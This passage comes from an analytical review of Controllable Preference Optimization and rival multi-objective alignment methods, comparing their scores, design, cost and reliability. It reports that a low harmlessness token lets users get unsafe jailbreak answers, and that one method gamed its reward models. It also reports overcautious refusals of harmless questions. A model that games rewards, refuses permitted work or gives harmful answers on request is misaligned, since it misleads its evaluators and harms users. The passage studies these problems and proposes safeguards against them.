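| CPO with `<Honesty:5>` | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO with `<Harmlessness:5>` | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO with a different token for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

CPO's headline average of 7.69 combines scores from three settings, taking helpfulness under `<Helpfulness:5>`, honesty under `<Honesty:5>` and harmlessness under `<Harmlessness:5>`. This average is almost a full point above Curry-DPO's. When the same token is used for all three scores, CPO averages 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the token, so its best setting ties with Curry-DPO. The paper's average of 6.70 for CPSFT also combines scores from different settings.

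The first version of the paper reported only the composite for CPO and claimed "Pareto improvements". The final version adds the three single settings, claims only "improvements", and acknowledges that one preference token can't balance the objectives in every situation.

The single settings still provide some evidence for CPO. With `<Honesty:5>`, it beats plain DPO on all three objectives, but its lead on harmlessness is only 0.13, and chance alone could move a score based on 200 yes-or-no results by about 0.7 in either direction. Compared with Curry-DPO, the same setting scores 0.44 higher on honesty but 0.68 lower on helpfulness, which is a trade-off.

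#### Choosing the token by type of request

A defender of CPO could reply that the setting can vary by prompt. A company could add `<Harmlessness:5>` to suspicious prompts and `<Helpfulness:5>` to ordinary ones, and the composite score would then fairly estimate the quality of the responses its users get.

This requires a way to sort the prompts. The benchmarks are already sorted, since every HackaPrompt item is an attack. In real use, a classifier would have to recognize attacks written to avoid detection.

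The table gives a rough idea of how accurate this classifier needs to be, assuming that the prompts it gets wrong are typical ones:

- An ordinary request that wrongly gets the harmlessness token scores 4.09 for helpfulness instead of 7.11. CPO loses its lead over Curry-DPO (6.90) once the classifier makes this mistake on about 7% of ordinary requests.
- A jailbreak that wrongly gets the helpfulness token scores 3.37 for harmlessness instead of 7.30. CPO stays ahead of Curry-DPO (5.02) until the classifier misses about 58% of jailbreaks.

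So the classifier can miss many attacks, but it must rarely raise a false alarm. A company with such a classifier could send a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt instead of using CPO. That would be safer, because about a quarter of CPO's answers on this test were still harmful. To be the better choice, CPO would have to give safe answers that are more useful than a refusal.

The composite better supports a different claim, that one CPO model can replace several specialists. In the first version, Guo and colleagues trained three specialist models, each on the highest-scoring responses for one objective, and reported that CPO beat every specialist on its own objective. The single-objective results above also fit this claim if those models were trained separately. The three versions of CPSFT followed by DPO average 7.60 at level 5, and one CPO model with switched tokens scores 7.69. A developer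 who already plans to serve three specialists could serve one CPO model instead and save the cost of the other two.

#### All three tokens at 5

Setting all three tokens to 5 on every prompt would be simpler and would need no classifier. Guo and colleagues report no benchmark results for this setting or for CPO without any tokens.

The all-5 result is the most useful, because the ranking formula gives little reason to expect an advantage at that setting. When the values of $\lambda$ are equal, CDPO ranks responses there just as ordinary DPO on the total score would. CPSFT might still help, since under the all-5 tokens the model learns only from responses with top marks on every objective, but only a test can show how much.

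The paper instead gives a case study of one question, about hiding money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty both at 5, the model listed ways to do it. When the researchers added `<Harmlessness:5>`, the model said doing so was illegal and unethical, and suggested lawful ways to manage and protect wealth.

The second answer is clearly safer, and GPT-4 also praised its helpfulness, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked. If "helpful" means doing what the user asked, the first answer still ranks higher, and helpfulness still conflicts with safety. GPT-4 judged helpfulness more generously here, within legal and ethical limits, and that definition removes much of the conflict without any new training method.

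### What happens to objectives without a token?

According to the formula, a prompt with only `<Helpfulness:5>` should still make the model as honest and harmless as it can be. In the test, the model given this prompt was less safe than one trained with plain DPO, scoring 3.37 for harmlessness against 5.14. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 200. In the case study, the model also gave the harmful answer when the prompt had no harmlessness token.

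With `<Harmlessness:5>` alone, CPO scored 4.09 for helpfulness and 6.37 for honesty, both lower than those of any other model in the comparison. Only `<Honesty:5>` left scores on the other two objectives at about the level of plain DPO.

The weights in the formula can't explain this. At the default $\lambda$, `<Helpfulness:5>` on its own halves the weight of helpfulness, so harmlessness should count for more than it does in ordinary DPO, and the model should have become safer.

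A more likely cause, though this is an inference, is that neither UltraFeedback nor UltraSafety came with scores for all three objectives. If Guo and colleagues attached only the tokens for which they had labels, helpfulness tokens appeared mostly on ordinary requests and harmlessness tokens mostly on dangerous ones. The model would never have learned that a jailbreak with `<Helpfulness:5>` still calls for a safe answer, and it might have learned to treat `<Harmlessness:5>` as a sign that the request is dangerous, which would make it needlessly cautious on MT-Bench.

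Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues scored the answers to each benchmark on all three objectives, and compared CPO with plain DPO and with "3H-Best", a model trained on the highest-rated responses. On MT-Bench, DPO's answers were more harmless than those of 3H-Best (7.28 against 6.89) but less helpful and less honest. On HaluEval 2.0, DPO's answers were more helpful but less honest and less harmless. CPO balanced the three objectives better than either model on all three benchmarks.

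In that experiment, CPO always received the token that suited the benchmark, such as `<Helpfulness:5>` on MT-Bench. So the model maintained its performance on the objectives without tokens when the token came with the kind of prompt it had probably accompanied in training. The failures in the main comparison came from pairing tokens with other kinds of prompts.

Guo and colleagues released their code and the UltraSafety data, so a developer can check this explanation by counting how often each token appears with each kind of prompt. If the combinations are missing, the remedy is to score every response on every objective before training, then test each token on all three benchmarks to see whether that worked.

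### How reliable are the scores?

GPT-4 provided most of the training labels and also judged the tests, using much the same honesty template for both. A model trained on GPT-4's honesty labels is therefore likely to score well when GPT-4 is the judge. This affects comparisons with open-source models such as Llama 2 more than comparisons with SFT, PPO and DPO, which used the same training data. Some later work separates labelling from judging. *OrthAlign* (2025), for instance, used Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, to judge harmlessness and a standard test program to measure truthfulness.

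GPT-4 also sometimes confused the objectives. In the case study, it criticized the first answer's honesty partly because the model hadn't refused, which is a matter of harmlessness.

To check GPT-4's scores, Guo and colleagues had people score a sample of CPO's answers. The averages were close:

| Test | Average from people | Average from GPT-4 | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.05 | 7.11 | 91.25% |
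| HaluEval 2.0 | 8.55 | 8.66 | 93.97% |
| HackaPrompt | 7.11 | 7.30 | 98.49% |

The paper doesn't define "similarity". Presumably it compares the two sets of scores answer by answer, because the ratios of the averages, about 99%, 99% and 97%, don't match the reported figures. If so, its meaning depends on what counts as a match and how often two raters would agree by chance. Even careless raters will often agree when most answers deserve high marks.

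The annotators also scored only CPO's answers. Their scores suggest that GPT-4 didn't greatly overrate those answers, but can't show whether people would prefer them to Curry-DPO's. Model judges can differ from people in ways that affect such comparisons. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found that GPT-4o mostly agreed with human evaluators but tended to favour completeness where people favoured directness.

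CPO's results also lack error margins, so small differences, such as the one between helpfulness levels 4 and 5, mean little. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a margin for every score in its comparison of multi-objective methods, which makes real gains much easier to distinguish from noise.

All of these results come from one Mistral model with seven billion parameters. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), other researchers later used CPO as a baseline on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but these were also small, with three to eight billion parameters.

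Guo and colleagues ran no dedicated tests of general knowledge or reasoning, such as MMLU. MT-Bench includes some maths, reasoning and coding, so a severe loss of ability would probably have lowered CPO's helpfulness score. A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed, so a developer would need to run dedicated tests before and after training, with the same tokens users will have.

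## How CPO compares with other ways of balancing several objectives

Before comparing CPO with other methods, a developer should check whether the objectives conflict. If two qualities improve together, one well-trained model can provide both, and adding controls for them would mostly let users make answers worse.

### Does the task need a control?

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two measurements that developers can make before this kind of training:

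- **Conflict rate:** the share of response pairs in the training data on which the two objectives favour different responses.
- **Correlation:** whether answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other, when an SFT model writes the answers and a reward model scores them.

They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. For each pair, they trained several models with MODPO, a form of DPO in which a weight sets the balance between two objectives, and checked whether both scores rose above the SFT model's. Human annotators had scored the responses in the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 had scored those in UltraFeedback. Verbosity appears twice in the table because they trained some models to be more verbose and others to be less verbose.

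| Objective paired with helpfulness | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Less verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18% | None |
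| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer. Correctness and helpfulness rose together at every weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez argue that a control for trading one off against the other would offer users a false choice. Brevity and helpfulness conflicted on most pairs, and changing the weight produced a clean trade-off between them.

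On UltraFeedback, the measurements predicted that both objectives would improve together, but they did not. The trained models rambled, with some averaging about 970 words per answer and repeating some four-word sequence in over 95% of their answers. When the researchers generated new answers from the same models with a repetition penalty, the answers were less than half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The penalty barely changed the HelpSteer scores. Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback therefore came from length and repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez leave the exact cause open because the same reward model scored both sets of answers. The new answers may be better, or the reward model may just give repetitive text lower scores.

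CPO takes its helpfulness and honesty scores from UltraFeedback. The two scores favour the same response on about 82% of the pairs that Tsoi and Dönmez counted, so on ordinary prompts there is little difference for a separate honesty token to capture. Tests of CPO should also record the length of the answers at each token level, because a judge that prefers long answers could mistake extra length, as in CPO's level-5 time-travel story, for control over helpfulness.

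There is a stronger case for making harmlessness adjustable. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model put two answers in the same order 26% of the time on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Chance would give 50%, so gains on one objective usually come with losses on the other.

Even this conflict is partly spurious. The harmlessness reward model, which other researchers had trained on HH-RLHF, rewarded refusals to questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model penalized the same refusals. CPO also takes some of its harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF, so its harmlessness token may partly control how often the model refuses needlessly.

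### Targets or weights?

If the task needs a control, the next choice is what the user should specify. In CPO, the user specifies a target level with tokens. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) also use target levels, given as reward scores in the prompt, and train by SFT, much as CPSFT does. Rewards-in-Context then has the model write new responses, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes on those.

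Other methods put weights in the prompt to show how much each objective matters relative to the rest. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, MO-ODPO, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Its prompts begin with a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". *Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, which states the weights in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

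The two kinds of request can lead to quite different answers. Suppose a model could give four answers to a question, with these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 5 |
| S | 2 | 2 |

Equal weights select Q, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 select P. No pair of positive weights selects S, because Q is better on both objectives. But with CPO, a user can request S by setting both tokens to 2.

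CPO's ranking formula penalizes answers that score above the requested level as well as those that score below it. Occasionally someone wants a deliberately mediocre answer, for instance to collect bad answers as training data. More often, a user might choose `<Helpfulness:3>` to mean "I don't need anything elaborate" and get a mediocre answer they didn't want. A developer could avoid this by replacing $\lvert p_i - c_i\rvert$ with $\max(0,\, c_i - p_i)$ in the formula, so that only shortfalls count and the token means "at least 3".

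A target may also be impossible to meet. None of the four answers scores 5 on both objectives, so if both tokens are set to 5, CPO's formula ranks Q first because it is the nearest. That's a sensible fallback, but an impossible honesty target may be harder to handle. "I don't know" scores only 3 for honesty, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't meet `<Honesty:5>` and may bluff. The published tests show no sign of this on average, since honesty was highest at level 5, but they don't separate the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

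Weights avoid both problems, but their practical effect is hard to predict. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* gives the example of "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe". The result depends on the scale of each reward and on which trade-offs the model can make, and users know neither. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the same weight gave different results when they changed the length limit on training examples. Weighted sums also can't reach the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards, whereas targets can in principle.

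Some methods mix the two. According to *One Model for All*, Rewards-in-Context lets users state weights and converts them into target scores, so users don't have to guess what is attainable. The method that paper proposes, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), puts weights in the prompt but also penalizes the model when its rewards stray too far from them. To compare the two, MOC rescales each reward:

$$\text{rescaled reward} = \frac{r - \text{running mean}}{2 \times \text{standard deviation}} + 1$$

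A weight of 0.2 corresponds to a reward 1.6 standard deviations below the running mean. A user who gives humour a low weight is therefore partly requesting an unfunny answer, although the other part of MOC's objective still rewards humour a little. Across eleven settings, the order of MOC's results matched the order of the weights, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.85 for Rewards-in-Context.

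Weights seem the safer default for most users, because even a careless user can't use them to request an answer that is worse on every objective. Targets suit people who need a particular level, such as researchers building a dataset of graded answers.

### What data and computing power does each method need?

The methods also differ in how many models the developer has to train:

| Method | Models to train | How users choose a trade-off | Training |
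|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per set of weights | Pick a model | Reinforcement learning |
| MODPO | One per set of weights | Pick a model | DPO with a correction |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | Blend models by weight | Reinforcement learning |
| SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context | One | Prompt | SFT |
| CPO | One | Prompt (levels) | SFT, then DPO |
| MO-ODPO | One | Prompt (weights) | DPO on new responses |
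| MOC, MAESTRO | One | Prompt (weights) | Reinforcement learning |

#### Methods that train several models

MODPO replaces the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the new quantity is

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big] - (1-w)\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

- $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, between 0 and 1.
- $y_w$ is the more helpful response and $y_l$ the less helpful one.
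- $r$ is a reward model for harmlessness.
- $\beta$ and $s$ have the same meanings as in ordinary DPO.

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO on helpfulness. Now suppose $w = 0.5$ and the more helpful response in a pair scores 2 points lower for harmlessness. At the start of training $s$ is zero, so $z = 2 \times (0 + 0.5 \times 2) = 2$ and the loss on that pair is about 0.13, compared with 0.69 when $w = 1$. The pair therefore has little influence on the model, which learns less from helpful answers that are also harmful.

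MODPO doesn't need reinforcement learning, but it still needs a separate model for each value of $w$. Tsoi and Dönmez tried two ways to cover the values between those of six trained models without more training. Averaging the parameters of the two nearest models came closer to a directly trained model than using the nearest one alone, with an average gap of 1.14 points against 1.69 on the scales of their reward models. Neither method was reliable at every weight.

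Rewarded Soups (2023) relies on the same kind of averaging. The developer trains one specialist per objective and blends their parameters in the proportions the user wants:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the specialist in objective $i$. Three objectives need three training runs, however many trade-offs users want. But the blends themselves receive no training. Gupta and colleagues also point out that making a new blend for each query raises the cost of serving the model.

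#### How MAESTRO trains one model

MAESTRO trains a single model on many sets of weights and tries to concentrate on the difficult ones. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws weights at random, writes them into a batch of prompts, and has the model answer.
2. Reward models score the answers on every objective.
3. The program shifts its random draw towards the weights for which the weighted scores were lowest.
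4. It draws new weights from the shifted distribution and trains the model on the weighted reward.

The shifting matters because the best mix of weights differs between tasks. In the paper's tests, drawing mostly balanced weights worked for trading off harmlessness and helpfulness, but gave almost no range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness.

On BeaverTails with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports these training costs on an A100 graphics processor:

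| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven runs | 101.94 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Rewarded Soups, two specialists | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

One MORLHF run works out to about 9.3 hours, so a MAESTRO run takes about as long as training for a single fixed trade-off. MAESTRO saves time because the run doesn't have to be repeated for each trade-off, so a developer who needs only one would save almost no time.

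This comparison doesn't include CPO. CPO also trains one model, but in two stages with three passes through the data in each, so it may still take a lot of compute. Its main advantage is simplicity, because once the scored responses exist, neither stage needs a reward model or new responses from the model being trained.

#### Scores for every response

Gupta and colleagues object to CPO's requirement that every response be scored on every objective. Datasets for different objectives usually contain different responses, and collecting the missing scores takes a lot of work and is probably expensive, even if an AI model provides them. CPO's own training data is missing some of these scores.

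MO-ODPO avoids this by using a separate reward model for each objective, which developers can train on separate datasets. At each step, the model in training writes two answers to a prompt, the reward models score both, and the answer with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one. *One Model for All* likewise presents MOC as needing no preference data, unlike CPO. MOC's final stage doesn't need any, but training its reward models does.

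The objection applies more to how Guo and colleagues got their scores than to CPO itself. A developer could score CPO's existing responses with the reward models that MO-ODPO uses. This would also fill in the missing scores that may have caused CPO's poor results on objectives without a token.

CPO's use of ready-made responses may be an advantage. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that MO-ODPO produced barely any range of trade-offs on Llama 2. If the model's two answers are too alike, changing the weights rarely changes which one is preferred, so the model doesn't learn to use the weights. The paper attributes the failure to its own setup, since Gupta and colleagues got a good range with different models and full fine-tuning. CPO is less exposed to this problem because its responses to each UltraFeedback prompt already differ widely.

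#### How far to trust the comparisons

Reward scores can also make a method look better than it is. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored each method's existing answers with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply on both datasets, apparently because it had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models without learning the qualities those scores were meant to measure.

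CPO could have the same weakness, because its first stage also trains on stated scores and GPT-4 was both labeller and judge. CDPO might reduce the problem by comparing responses directly. Scoring CPO's answers with a judge unrelated to GPT-4 would be an easy way to check.

The rankings of the older methods also vary from paper to paper. On helpfulness and harmlessness, *One Model for All* puts Rewards-in-Context slightly ahead of Rewarded Soups in overall coverage of the trade-offs (9.26 against 8.91), but *Which Preferences to Train On?* puts it well behind (6.60 against 8.79). Both papers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but with different prompts. MAESTRO doesn't win everywhere either, since on summarization another method did better for its worst-served users.

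None of the papers that introduced MO-ODPO, MOC or MAESTRO lists CPO among its baselines, so a developer choosing between CPO and these methods has to judge them by their designs or run the comparison.

### Who should set the level?

All of these methods assume that somebody knows the right setting for each objective. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often don't. For example, someone asking for advice on a sensitive political topic may not know how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference Orchestrator predicts a weight for each objective from the prompt.

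The method learns from existing preference data. Reward models score the preferred response to each prompt on every objective, and a formula converts the scores into weights that sum to one. At the formula's simplest setting, a preferred response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness gets weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

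The weak point is the assumption that a high score shows what mattered. A soup recipe may score high for harmlessness just because soup isn't dangerous, and the conversion then gives harmlessness a large weight for no good reason. Even so, the predicted weights did much better than equal weights when Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on UltraFeedback. The win rate rose from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, two tests of general answer quality. (The second gain partly reflects a weak baseline, as plain DPO reached 49.0%.)

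A similar network could choose CPO's tokens so that users don't have to. But those tests don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, in which people try to disguise what they want. If a system infers the setting from the prompt, a disguised request could also trick it into choosing the wrong setting.

#### Misuse of the harmlessness control

A more obvious danger of letting users choose is misuse. With `<Harmlessness:1>`, a model trained with CPO answered only about 16% of jailbreak prompts safely, so a malicious user could easily get harmful answers by choosing that setting. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of giving everyone full access. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that adjustable weights have the same problem, because a user can put all the weight on helpfulness.

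The simplest remedy is for the developer to fix the harmlessness token and let users set only the others. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is broadly similar in that models should serve what people value, but only within firm boundaries the company sets.

With CPO, a developer who fixes the preference token also has to remove any that users type, because the tokens are ordinary text. Fixing the harmlessness token at 5 for every request could make the model overcautious, given how far helpfulness fell when `<Harmlessness:5>` was the only token. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can change the token.

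A sturdier approach is to build a minimum into training, so that no setting requests harmful answers. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proposes a method of this kind, MOPO, which improves one objective while holding the others above a threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\ P_1(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_2(\pi) \ge b$$

- $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model.
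- $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on the main objective and on the protected one, averaged over prompts.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for drifting.
- $b$ is the minimum.

This minimum protects only the average, $P_2$, so a model can meet it while giving dangerous answers to a few prompts. The minimum can also fall, because the right value of $b$ is hard to know in advance and MOPO regularly resets it to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the model scores 0.60, the minimum becomes 0.54. If the model then slips to 0.54, the next minimum is about 0.49. In a test with three objectives, MOPO had the highest helpfulness of the multi-objective methods (0.39) but scored 0.17 for harmlessness, below the 0.23 of a rival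 method, PARM.

A developer using CPO could build the training pairs so that a harmless response is always preferred to a harmful one, whatever the tokens request. The developer would also have to remove the harmful responses from CPSFT, since that stage teaches the model to produce them on request. Users could then no longer get harmful answers just by changing a number, though a determined attacker might still get them. The model would also lose the ability to write toxic examples for a safety filter.
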